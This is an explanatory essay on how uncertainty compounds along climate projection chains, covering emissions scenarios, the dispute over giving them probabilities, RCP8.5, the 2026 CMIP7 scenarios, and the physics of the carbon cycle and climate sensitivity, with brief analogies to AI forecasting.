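# The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections and what AI forecasting can take from it

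## What the cascade of uncertainty is and how errors combine along a chain

Climate scientists project the future climate by running models in sequence, each of which starts from the results of the one before. Emissions go into a model of the carbon cycle, its results go into a model of the climate, and so on down to crops, floods and economic effects. Each model has its own errors and also inherits errors from earlier models, so the range of possible outcomes tends to widen at each step. Researchers call this widening the cascade of uncertainty. A planner choosing the height of a sea wall works near the end of the sequence, where the range is usually widest.

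### The links of the climate chain

A link is a step in the chain that turns the output of the previous step into the input for the next. Some researchers divide the chain more finely than others, but eight links cover it.

1. Society: population, income, technology and policy shape how much energy people use and how they produce it.
2. Emissions: burning fuel, clearing forest and farming release carbon dioxide, methane and other greenhouse gases.
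3. Concentrations: plants and oceans absorb part of the carbon dioxide, and the rest builds up in the air.
4. Global temperature: the added gases trap heat, and the planet warms until it again loses as much energy as it takes in.
5. Regional climate: temperature, rainfall and extremes change by different amounts in different places.
6. Impacts: the changed weather alters harvests, river flows, ecosystems and people's health.
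7. Economic damage: economists convert those impacts into lost output or welfare.
8. Response: governments, firms and households cut emissions or adapt, which in turn changes the society at the top of the list.

Knowing one link in the chain perfectly does not remove the uncertainty at the next. For example, the Environmental Defense Fund (2008), an American campaign group, says that even someone who knew all future emissions exactly could not predict exactly how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere would hold.

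Modellers usually start the chain with a scenario, an internally consistent description of a possible future. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defined a scenario as a plausible future "without estimation of its likelihood". For the physical links, modellers use an ensemble, a set of simulations that differ in model, parameters or starting conditions and so show a spread of outcomes. *Uncertainty in regional climate modelling* (Foley, 2010) describes two common designs. A multimodel ensemble pools the models of different research groups, often whichever are available. A perturbed physics ensemble consists of many runs of one model with slightly altered parameters.

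Ensembles tend to get smaller as the chain gets longer. The volunteer computing project climateprediction.net produced global ensembles of several thousand runs, while the regional ensembles that Foley lists had 8, 10 and 25 members. So few runs give a poor estimate of the full range.

Some researchers instead build an integrated assessment model, which combines the economy, emissions, climate and often damages in one system. Combining them does not establish how likely any result is. The IPCC said that the integrated assessment models of the mid-1990s gave plausible outcomes but typically no information on their likelihood.

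### From "explosion" to pyramid

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, drew the widening range in 1983. Later writers disagree about what he called it. *Navigating Cascades of Uncertainty* (Smith, Wilby and colleagues, 2018) credits him with "uncertainty explosion". *Aggregation and the Cascade of Uncertainty*, a passage of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, credits him with "cascade of uncertainty" and attributes "uncertainty explosion" to Ann Henderson-Sellers, a climate scientist at Macquarie University in Sydney. Henderson-Sellers's own 1993 paper, *An Antipodean Climate of Uncertainty?*, supports the 2018 account, because it reports an existing claim that uncertainty "explodes" and offers "cascade" as a less emotive word.

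Henderson-Sellers drew the process as a collapse of confidence. Her diagram runs from one climate model to many, then from one impact model to many, and ends at policy with a question mark on either side. She also drew a shortcut past the impact models, because governments may act on a strong scientific statement before anyone has assessed the impacts. She held that the overall range grows as long as each stage has some uncertainty, but admitted that nobody knew by how much. One reviewer of her draft thought impacts were probably less uncertain than the climate change itself, while another thought the models that apply climate results were more uncertain still. She left the matter open, writing of an "explosion, cascade or slump".

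By the end of the decade the idea had a standard diagram. Foley traces the term "cascade" in regional modelling to Mitchell and Hulme in 1999, and reproduces a layered figure that Jones published in 2000, running from socio-economic assumptions down to the range of possible impacts. The IPCC printed versions in the impacts and physical science volumes of its 2001 assessment. In *Robust adaptation to climate change* (2010), Wilby and Dessai drew the pyramid that later authors have reused. It widens from future society at the tip, through emissions, climate models, regional scenarios and impact models, to local impacts and adaptation at the base.

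Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, objected that the pyramid makes the layers look equally important. Their importance depends on the timescale, region and impact in question, he wrote in *The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections*, a post on his Climate Lab Book site. He redrew the upper layers from real model runs to show the difference.

### How the errors combine

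Suppose that each link multiplies what it receives by an uncertain number. Many links behave roughly like this: a certain fraction of emissions stays in the air, and a certain amount of warming follows from a given amount of heating. The final result is then a product, *Y* = *X*₁ × *X*₂ × … × *X*ₙ. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the variance of a sum obeys a standard rule:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln Y)=\sum_i \sigma_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

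Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of link *i*, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of links *i* and *j*. The terms that contain ρ are the covariance terms, which are zero when the errors are independent.

Suppose a chain has three links, each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, so that the true multiplier has a 90% probability of lying between half and twice the best estimate. Multiplying the tops of the three ranges gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the errors are independent, their variances add on the logarithmic scale, so the width grows by a factor of √3 and the combined factor is 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3. If each pair of links has a correlation of 0.5, the covariance terms double the variance, and the combined factor is 2 to the power √6, or about 5.5.

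The table applies this to a best estimate of 100. Its last column assumes the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.

| Assumption about the three links | Combined factor | 90% range | Chance of a result above 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 3.3 | 30 to 332 | about 1 in 450 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 5.5 | 18 to 546 | about 1 in 45 |
| Extremes stacked (perfect correlation) | 8 | 12.5 to 800 | 1 in 20 |

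Stacking the extremes therefore amounts to assuming that the errors are perfectly correlated. The longer the chain, the more this assumption widens the combined range. With eight links, each uncertain by a factor of two, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 256 if the extremes are stacked and about 7 if the errors are independent.

Assuming that errors are independent often understates the combined uncertainty, though. Foley describes how warming thaws permafrost, which may then release carbon and methane and cause more warming. If the climate warms more than expected, concentrations will probably also rise more than expected, and the errors in those two links will have the same sign. Analysts rarely have good data on such correlations, and in this example raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 moves the top of the range from 332 to 546.

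The pyramid shows only an outline, which can lead readers to stack the extremes. Its outer corner is the path that takes the most extreme branch at every layer, and the drawing doesn't show how rarely that happens. For example, a chain of three links, each of which can halve a value, leave it unchanged or double it, has 27 possible paths. One ends at 8 times the starting value, one ends at an eighth of it, and 19 end within a factor of 2 of it. If all the paths are equally likely, the result stays within a factor of 2 about 70% of the time and reaches each extreme about 4% of the time.

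The IPCC warned in 2001 that when analysts feed the upper and lower limits of one range into the next model, the range of impacts commonly becomes too wide to help anyone choose an adaptation. Foley's review compares two ranges for warming by 2100. The IPCC's range across the full set of emissions scenarios was 1.4 to 5.8 °C. Wigley and Raper in 2001 treated every scenario as equally likely, allowed for other main uncertainties, and obtained a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9 °C for a world without climate policy. Some of the narrowing comes from cutting off the outermost 10% of outcomes. The rest depends on weighting the scenarios equally, which is an assumption about how people will behave.

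Stacking extremes does not give a likely range, but it is useful when an engineer needs only a credible worst case, for example to set the height of a flood defence or the elevation of a nuclear plant. Smith and colleagues call this method "bounding" and recommend it for such cases. British regulators ask the developers of new nuclear sites to consider a high-end but plausible scenario of this sort.

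Nor does every link widen the range. One reason is a saturating response, in which the output reacts less and less as the input grows. If a crop fails completely above a certain temperature, a projection two degrees past that point and one five degrees past it give the same harvest, and the disagreement between them stops mattering. The formula can take this in. When a 1% change in the input produces a change of β% in the output, the link multiplies the incoming spread by β before it adds its own:

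$$\sigma_{\text{out}}^2=\beta^2\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{link}}^2$$

With β at 0.5, an incoming error of a factor of 4 shrinks to a factor of 2, and adding the link's own factor of 1.5 brings the total to only about 2.2. A steep response amplifies the incoming error. With β at 2, a factor of 2 becomes a factor of 4 before the link adds any error of its own.

Errors can also offset each other. If two links are each uncertain by a factor of 2 and their errors have a correlation of −0.5, the combined uncertainty is also a factor of 2. At −0.8, it falls to about 1.55. Hawkins suggested that errors might offset each other this way in estimates of heat stress, which depends on humidity as well as temperature. If the models that warm a region most also dry its air most, the two errors push the estimate in opposite directions. He cited no study for this, but even the possibility means that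 Henderson-Sellers's rule, that the range grows as long as every stage is uncertain, does not hold in general.

The same arithmetic supports his complaint about equal layers. If one link is uncertain by a factor of 4 and two others by a factor of 1.5, all independent, the combined factor is about 4.5. Perfect knowledge of both smaller links would reduce it only to 4, so spending research money on them would reduce the combined uncertainty very little.

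### Uncertainty with and without probabilities

All of this assumes that each link has a variance, but for some links nobody can defend an estimate of it. Foley borrows a scheme from Stirling that sorts cases by how much people know about the outcomes and their likelihoods. Analysts can use observed frequencies where the basis for probabilities is firm, subjective probabilities where it is weak, and only scenarios where there is none.

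Researchers can assign probabilities to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Lempert and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, note that several research groups had derived probability distributions for it by statistically comparing model results with recent climate records. But emissions depend on choices that people have yet to make, and Foley concludes that there can be no basis for assigning probabilities to them. She adds that publishing a bleak scenario might itself lead people to avoid it, a problem that does not arise with the physics of clouds.

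New and Hulme, in *Representing uncertainty in climate change scenarios*, separated "incomplete" knowledge, which research can improve, from "unknowable" knowledge, and tried to quantify some of both. They used a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, runs the chain, and repeats this many times to build a distribution of results. Their inputs included emissions, climate sensitivity and the differences between climate models, and they produced probabilities for changes in British temperature and rainfall. These probabilities are only as reliable as those assigned to the inputs. The IPCC noted in 2001 that no one had yet published such an analysis running all the way from emissions to a damage estimate.

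Some researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts cannot agree on the models or on the probabilities of their inputs. A chain that starts with emissions scenarios has this problem from the first link. An analyst can still use the variance rule to combine the uncertainties in the later links, but this gives a separate range for each scenario. Merging those ranges into one requires someone to choose how much weight each scenario gets.

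People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) work with a similar chain. Investment pays for the chips and electricity that supply compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Because better algorithms get the same result from less calculation, forecasters convert compute into effective compute. From effective compute they estimate capability, meaning the tasks a system can do, and from capability the effect on the economy. Several of these steps are multiplied together, their errors may well be correlated, and future investment, like future emissions, depends on decisions not yet made. Smith and colleagues hold that the cascade applies to any modelling study, including economic ones, in which one model's output drives another. Climate researchers have had four decades to find ways to combine, report and sometimes avoid the widening range, and AI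 forecasters may be able to borrow some of them.

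## Emissions scenarios and the dispute over giving them probabilities

Climate modellers need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit, but they can't calculate this from physics because emissions depend on births, incomes, inventions and laws decades from now. Researchers describe possible futures in scenarios, and for a quarter of a century they have argued over whether to say how likely each one is.

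### From a storyline to a table of emissions

A scenario begins with a storyline, a short prose description of how society develops. In one storyline, countries turn inward, put up trade barriers and stop cooperating on the climate. In another, they grow rich quickly on coal, oil and gas. Demographers and economists then turn the storyline into paths for population and income in each country up to 2100. Modelling teams feed those paths into an integrated assessment model, which calculates how much energy people would use, which fuels would supply it and how much land farms and forests would occupy. The model outputs yearly emissions of each gas and land-use data.

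A simple product lies behind most of this:

$$\text{emissions}=\text{population}\times\frac{\text{income}}{\text{person}}\times\frac{\text{emissions}}{\text{unit of income}}$$

The last factor, carbon intensity, falls as economies waste less energy and switch to cleaner fuels. Suppose population grows by 0.5% a year and income per person by 2%, while carbon intensity falls by 2.5%. The three rates roughly cancel, so emissions stay flat. If carbon intensity falls by 3.5% a year instead, emissions more than halve in 75 years. If it falls by only 2%, they rise by about 45%. A disagreement of one or two percentage points about how fast technology and policy will lower carbon intensity is therefore enough to produce very different climate projections.

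Two models can also get different emissions from one storyline. In *Ozone pollution reduction partially offsets the negative impact of climate change mitigation*, the modelling teams all used the same population and income paths, but each made its own assumptions about technology, diet, land use and trade. Organisers of the large international exercises collect several versions of each scenario and pick one, called the marker, for the climate models to run.

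### Three families of scenarios

The IPCC's 1992 scenarios concentrated on greenhouse gas emissions. Its next set, in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), gave much more attention to the kind of society that would produce each emissions path. It had four storylines and 40 scenarios, which covered demographic, economic and technological change and included sulphur pollution, which cools the climate. None of the scenarios included climate policies, so researchers could not use them to study what a determined effort to cut emissions would achieve. Research also had to be done in sequence, with climate modellers waiting for the emissions scenarios and impact researchers waiting for the climate results.

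The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which the IPCC used in its assessment of 2013 and 2014, started instead from radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by a factor such as added carbon dioxide. Researchers reviewed the published scenarios and picked four levels of forcing for the year 2100. The pathways, RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, are named after these levels in watts per square metre. Climate modellers could start work at once, and the lowest pathway finally gave them a scenario with deep emissions cuts. However, the RCPs did not include a shared set of assumptions about society, so researchers studying how many people would live on a flooding coast needed population projections from another source.

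The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) filled that gap. *Climate Change and Health under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathway Framework* explains that their designers placed five pathways along two axes, one for how hard it would be for a society to cut emissions and one for how hard it would be to adapt. The four corners are sustainability (SSP1), rivalry between regions (SSP3), deep inequality (SSP4) and growth powered by fossil fuels (SSP5), with a middle road (SSP2) between them. Each pathway has a baseline and versions with enough climate policy to limit forcing to a given level. Labels combine the pathway and the forcing level, so SSP2-4.5 means the middle-road society with a forcing of 4.5 watts per square metre in 2100.

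Each new family of scenarios made older studies harder to use. The papers reviewed in *Climate change, malaria and neglected tropical diseases* used so many different scenarios that their conclusions generally could not be compared directly.

### Why the split let groups work in parallel

Separating society from forcing works because a climate model needs very little information about society. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it. One group can therefore simulate the climate at 4.5 watts while economists work out which of the five societies could stay at that level and at what cost. Impact researchers then combine the two sets of results, sometimes holding one fixed and varying the other. *Future socioeconomic conditions may have a larger impact than climate change* paired a single climate pathway, RCP8.5, with three different societies for the Baltic Sea in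 the 2050s. The choice of society may matter more than the warming for the nutrients that reach the sea.

One weak point of the method is that soot, sulphur and land clearing act locally, so two societies with equal global forcing might still have different regional climates. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, who design the scenarios for climate models, write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) that the limited research so far supports treating such societies as equivalent, but they ask for more. CMIP7 is the seventh round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which organises common experiments for the world's climate models.

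The other weak point is that modellers leave climate damage out of the socioeconomic pathways so that impact researchers don't count it twice. The economy in a very hot scenario therefore grows as if the heat did no harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that their judgements about which futures are plausible depend on this assumption, especially in the highest-emissions scenarios.

### Schneider against the scenario builders

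The 2000 *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* declined to call any of its scenarios more likely than another. Stephen Schneider, who had drawn the widening range in 1983, objected in a 2001 commentary in *Nature*. He argued that governments have to judge the risk of dangerous warming, and that if the experts who built the scenarios don't give probabilities, people who know less will make up their own. The easiest way to do that is to treat every scenario as equally likely, as Wigley and Raper did the same year.

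Weighting scenarios equally can produce badly wrong probabilities. Suppose four scenarios lead to warming of 2, 3, 4 and 5 °C, and a reservoir fails above 3.5 °C. Equal weights put the chance of failure at 50%. Experts who gave the 4 °C and 5 °C scenarios probabilities of 15% and 5% would put it at 20%. If another team then publishes a second scenario that ends at 5 °C, the equal-weights estimate rises to 60%, although the actual risk has not changed.

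Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the 2000 scenarios, replied in *Nature* that summer. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments, and that nobody can repeat the century. They also argued that social trends depend on one another, so an analyst cannot combine values freely. Low fertility and high infant mortality, for example, rarely go together. They feared that probabilities assigned by experts would be spurious and would lead people to dismiss the uncertainty.

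The objection about repetition does not refute Schneider, because he wanted subjective probabilities, which express a degree of belief and need no repeated trials. Dependence between variables makes the statistics harder, but an analyst can estimate how the variables move together. Human choice is the more serious difficulty. An engineer on the coast of a small country has no more control over the world's emissions than over the weather, so probabilities for them are useful. But for a conference negotiating global cuts, a single probability would include a forecast of its own decision. Analysts can avoid part of this problem with conditional probabilities. For example, they can estimate the likely range of emissions if present policies continue.

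Refusing to assign probabilities also has a downside. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* acknowledges that there is no consensus on how likely different emissions outcomes are, but warns that poorly calibrated projections lead to poor decisions about risk.

In 2021, Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery, statisticians at the University of Washington, published probabilities for future warming. They fitted a statistical model to each country's past population, income per person and carbon intensity, then ran it forward many times. On current trends, they found a 5% chance of keeping warming below 2 °C by 2100. If every country met its pledge under the Paris Agreement and kept cutting at the same rate after 2030, the chance rose to 26%. For a 50% chance, emissions would have to fall by 1.8% a year, compared with the 1% a year that the pledges required. Negotiators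 can use odds like these, which are conditional on what countries do.

In a 2022 study led from the American research institute Resources for the Future, Kevin Rennert and colleagues combined statistical projections of population and economic growth with interviews in which experts gave ranges for future emissions, allowing for changes in policy. The interviewers also asked questions to which they already knew the answers, to test how well each expert judged uncertainty. The team produced a large set of matched paths for population, income and emissions up to 2300, and used them to estimate the monetary value of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

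A model fitted to past data will probably underestimate the chance of an unprecedented change. Experts can imagine such a change, but the ranges they give depend on which experts the team invited. Readers should first ask which policy assumptions lie behind these probabilities, because those assumptions can matter more than the statistical method.

### RCP8.5 and the phrase "business as usual"

The history of the highest pathway largely supports Schneider's warning. In 2007 researchers chose a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre to represent the upper 10th percentile of available scenarios. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that this did not mean a 10% chance of exceeding that level, because nobody had designed the scenarios to be equally likely.

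RCP8.5 describes a world of high population growth, slow income growth, modest gains in energy efficiency and no climate policy. Many readers took "no climate policy" to mean that people carry on as they are, and then came to treat the pathway as the most likely future. *How will air quality effects on human health, crops and ecosystems change* calls RCP8.5 a business-as-usual scenario. So does *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a South Korean study, which compares 4.8 °C of warming under RCP8.5 with 2.8 °C under RCP4.5 to show what policy can achieve. If current trends lead to less than 4.8 °C, the study overstates how much warming policy would avoid.

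Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, noted that a sizeable share of recent impact studies focused on RCP8.5, even though several researchers had criticised its large expansion of coal use. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (January 2020), Hausfather and Peters urged climate researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They wrote that RCP8.5 would require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century.

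Some climate scientists disliked the article. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid cuts had drawn heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. This objection concerns how others used the argument and does not address the coal figures. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was willing to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but did not think doing so settled anything of substance.

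The main defence of RCP8.5 came from Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the pathway, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. But fifteen years of agreement is weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways start close together and take decades to separate. In the same comparison with the newer SSP scenarios, SSP2-4.5 and SSP4-6.0 fit near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5.

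Supporters of the pathway also pointed to feedbacks that many climate models leave out, such as the release of carbon from thawing ground. If these prove large, concentrations could rise steeply even while people emit less. But that argument is about how the land and oceans respond, which modellers can study directly without assuming unrealistically high coal use.

A very high pathway is still useful as a stress test for engineers who need a credible worst case and for scientists looking for the point at which an ice sheet collapses. RCP8.5 served that purpose reasonably well. Problems began when the same runs were also used as the expected future, often under a label that didn't indicate which use was meant.

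### The 2026 scenarios

Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the next round of scenarios, write that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They find that many of the lowest paths from the previous round no longer match trends in the 2020s either, so the seven new scenarios cover a range that is narrower at both ends.

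| Scenario | Path of emissions |
|---|---|
| High | As high as the designers judge plausible, with climate policies rolled back |
| High-to-Low | Close to High until mid-century, then deep cuts to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Medium | Policies in force in 2025 continue |
| Medium-to-Low | Stronger cuts come late, with net zero carbon dioxide around 2100 |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C, with net zero carbon dioxide around 2070 |
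| Very Low | Peak warming as low as plausible, and back below 1.5 °C by 2100 |
| Low-to-Negative | A larger overshoot of 1.5 °C, then heavy removal of carbon dioxide from the air |

At the top of this range, emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's. The designers expect warming in 2100 of between about 1.5 and almost 3.5 °C across the scenarios. These warming figures are preliminary and come from a simple climate model, and warming would be greater if the climate reacted more strongly than expected. The judgement does not cover later centuries. The designers extend every scenario to 2500, and the High scenario leads to long-term warming of around 6 °C. They also state that High is not business as usual, since it requires a deep departure from current trends.

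They include only plausible scenarios, which they define as those with a non-negligible likelihood of occurring. They cite recent attempts to assign probabilities, including those by Liu and Raftery and by Rennert and colleagues, and call such studies valuable, but say that they need methodological choices and subjective judgements "that are not widely shared across the community". They leave the question of how likely each scenario is to later research.

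This reasoning is only partly convincing. Saying that a scenario has a non-negligible likelihood is a probability judgement without a number, and the designers admit that plausibility is subjective. They also expect people to regard High and Very Low as less likely than the scenarios between them, since they built both to push at the limits, so they have already made a rough ranking. They have avoided giving figures that many of their colleagues would reject, which is sensible for a project that needs modelling groups around the world to run the same experiments. But Schneider's problem remains. The designers say that Medium is not a "most likely" scenario either, yet a planner who wants one expected future will probably choose it.

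The previous round of scenarios also suffered from delay. Getting from the integrated assessment models to finished climate runs took from 2015 to 2020, and by then the first five projected years had already passed. Impact researchers started even later because they first had to adapt the results to local scales. The new scenarios match measured emissions for 2023 and diverge from 2026, so they reflect the pandemic and recent trends in natural gas. Even so, the first planning meeting took place in June 2023, and the climate models were not due to start until spring 2026. Most of the new runs will use emissions instead of concentrations as input, so the range of projections will include uncertainty about the carbon cycle.

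### A driver that the pathways leave out

Producing scenarios faster would not help if the storylines omit a cause of change. Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* that the SSPs omit AI, which already shapes how societies develop and could affect every driver in the pathways, so it could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. Their article is a commentary and does not estimate the size of the effect. AI could raise emissions by increasing demand for electricity and goods, or lower them by speeding up the development of clean technology. Their argument does show that the difference between SSP1 and SSP5 is a poor guide to the total uncertainty, because the designers did not consider how AI might change any of the five societies.

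Henrik Carlsen, a researcher at the Stockholm Environment Institute, sees three ways forward (Rylander, 2024, *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?*). Researchers might give up on long-term social scenarios, replace fixed storylines with a database of factors to combine as each study requires, or use AI to help write the scenarios.

Some researchers have instead started by adding to the existing pathways. Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, used historical data on 62 countries to project the spread of digital technology in each of the five pathways. This is useful, but past adoption of digital technology may be a poor guide to systems that can do a growing share of human work. A companion study, *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (2026), found that few existing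 projections of AI's electricity use look more than five years ahead, while climate scenarios need figures for the next 75.

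## From emissions to global temperature

Once a scenario fixes the emissions, the next steps are physical. Most of the uncertainty in these steps comes from how the planet responds to the trapped heat, and for about forty years scientists made little progress in narrowing it.

### How much carbon stays in the air

People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The IPCC's 2021 assessment found that land and oceans had absorbed about 56% of emissions over the previous six decades, leaving 44% in the air. Every 7.8 billion tonnes or so that stays in the air raises the concentration by one part per million (ppm), so the concentration climbs by a little over 2 ppm a year.

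The share of emitted carbon dioxide that stays in the air may grow. Warm water holds less dissolved gas, and seawater that has already absorbed a lot of carbon dioxide absorbs less of each additional tonne. Microbes in warmer soil break down dead plants faster and release their carbon. Extra carbon dioxide also makes plants grow faster and take up more carbon, until they run short of water or nitrogen. Researchers call the effect of warming on these ocean and land sinks the carbon-cycle feedback.

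In the IPCC's 2021 projections, land and oceans absorb 70% of the carbon dioxide emitted between 1850 and 2100 under the lowest-emissions scenario, but 38% under the highest. Warming explains only part of that gap, because they also absorb a smaller share when emissions rise quickly.

### Forcing and the logarithm

Radiative forcing rises with the logarithm of the concentration. The usual approximation is

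$$\Delta F = 5.35\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)\ \text{watts per square metre}$$

where *C* is the new concentration and *C*₀ the old one. A doubling gives 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre, and more recent estimates are closer to 4. Carbon dioxide already blocks nearly all the heat radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so extra gas works mainly at the edges of that band. Going from 560 to 1,120 ppm therefore adds about as much forcing as going from 280 to 560 did. Each further tonne has less effect, while weaker sinks leave more of it in the air, which is one reason why warming is nearly proportional to total emissions.

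A 10% error in the carbon dioxide concentration shifts the forcing by about 0.5 watts per square metre, whatever the starting level. Climate models have much larger errors in the energy flows they simulate. In *Optimizing climate models with process knowledge, resolution, and artificial intelligence*, Tapio Schneider, Leung and Wills (2024) put the typical error at the top of the atmosphere at around 10 watts per square metre, more than twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. (Stephen Schneider, who drew the widening range, is a different person.) Modellers still get useful results because they compare two runs of the same model, and much of the error is common to both.

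Climate models differ more in how they respond to forcing than in the forcing itself. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cited a study in which differences in feedbacks contributed almost three times as much to the range of climate sensitivity as differences in forcing.

### The ocean delays the warming

Climate sensitivity describes the eventual warming, but the deep ocean takes centuries to warm up. Two equations capture most of the delay:

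$$c\,\frac{dT}{dt}=F-\lambda T-\gamma\,(T-T_d),\qquad c_d\,\frac{dT_d}{dt}=\gamma\,(T-T_d)$$

Here *T* and *T*_d are the warming of the surface and the deep ocean, and *c* and *c*_d are their heat capacities. The planet sends λ extra watts per square metre to space for each degree of surface warming, and γ sets how fast heat passes into the deep ocean. When both layers stop warming, *T* equals *F*/λ, so a sensitivity of 3 °C corresponds to a λ of about 1.23.

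If carbon dioxide doubles suddenly and γ is 0.7, a typical value, surface warming approaches *F*/(λ + γ), or 1.9 °C, within a few decades. It then rises slowly towards 3 °C as the deep ocean catches up. If the sensitivity were 6 °C instead of 3 °C, the early warming would be 2.8 °C, so doubling the sensitivity raises the warming of the first decades by less than half. A high sensitivity therefore matters less for planning for 2060 than for the climate centuries from now.

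Because warming lags behind the rise in carbon dioxide, researchers use several measures. The transient climate response is the warming reached when the carbon dioxide concentration, rising by 1% a year, has doubled, which takes about 70 years. Effective climate sensitivity is estimated from the first 150 years after a simulated quadrupling of carbon dioxide, extrapolated to the point where the planet is back in energy balance. According to Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, effective sensitivity has a correlation of 0.95 with the warming that models simulate for this century under high emissions.

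### Why climate sensitivity has a long upper tail

If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Clouds change as well. If these feedbacks together add *f* degrees for each degree of total warming, then ΔT = ΔT₀ + *f*ΔT, which rearranges to

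$$\Delta T=\frac{\Delta T_0}{1-f}$$

With ΔT₀ at 1.2 °C and *f* at 0.65, the total is 1.2 ÷ 0.35, or 3.4 °C.

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this equation to explain why the range of climate sensitivity estimates had stayed so wide. They took feedback strengths from two comparisons of climate models, Colman (2003) and Soden and Held (2006). In the table, "lapse rate" means the rate at which air cools with height, and each figure comes with its standard deviation.

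| Feedback factor | Colman | Soden and Held |
|---|---|---|
| Water vapour and lapse rate | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Clouds | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.12 |
| Reflection from snow and ice | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
| Total | 0.70 ± 0.14 | 0.62 ± 0.13 |

Clouds account for about 60% of the variance in total feedback in the first comparison and nearly 90% in the second, even though they are not the largest feedback. Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) reports that differences in how models treat clouds cause more than half of the variation between their predictions. George Matheou, a cloud physicist at the University of Connecticut, told the magazine that an error of 2 or 3% in cloud cover changes the projected warming by several degrees.

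If *f* is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, the central sensitivity is 1.2 ÷ 0.35, or 3.4 °C. The sensitivity is 2.5 °C (1.2 ÷ 0.48) one standard deviation down, at *f* = 0.52, and 5.5 °C (1.2 ÷ 0.22) one standard deviation up, at *f* = 0.78. The error in *f* is symmetric, but the sensitivity falls by only 0.9 °C and rises by 2.1 °C. At two standard deviations the range is 2.0 to 13.3 °C. As *f* approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, so a small error in a feedback causes a large error in the warming.

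Roe and Baker concluded that this shape is inevitable whenever the total feedback is strongly positive. More controversially, they also claimed that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range. They expected the next IPCC report to give much the same range as the 2007 report.

The total in the table assumes that errors in the separate feedbacks are independent, but they may not be. Huybers (2010), in *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, examined 12 model runs and found that those with strong cloud feedback tended to have weaker feedbacks elsewhere. The 95% range for climate sensitivity was 2.1 to 5.5 °C, and it widened to 1.9 to 8.0 °C when he removed this offsetting. The narrower range is right if the offset is physical, but it understates the uncertainty if the offset arises because modellers adjust their models towards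 a familiar answer.

### Would better knowledge narrow the range?

The next table uses the same formula, with *f* following a bell curve that has a mean of 0.65 and varying width. The last column includes the small share of cases with *f* above 1, which would mean runaway warming and are physically impossible.

| Standard deviation of *f* | Sensitivity at ± one standard deviation | Chance of 4.5 to 8 °C | Chance above 8 °C |
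|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.2 to 8.0 °C | 18% | 16% |
| 0.13 | 2.5 to 5.5 °C | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 2.7 to 4.8 °C | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 3.0 to 4.0 °C | 5% | almost zero |

Roe and Baker based their claim largely on the third column, where halving the error from 0.20 to 0.10 leaves the chance unchanged. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, objected that the probability that sensitivity falls in a fixed interval is a poor measure of the distribution's width. For any interval above the centre, that probability rises as the distribution spreads out, then levels off and falls. But the standard deviation of sensitivity shrinks almost in proportion to the error in *f*, and faster when the error is large.

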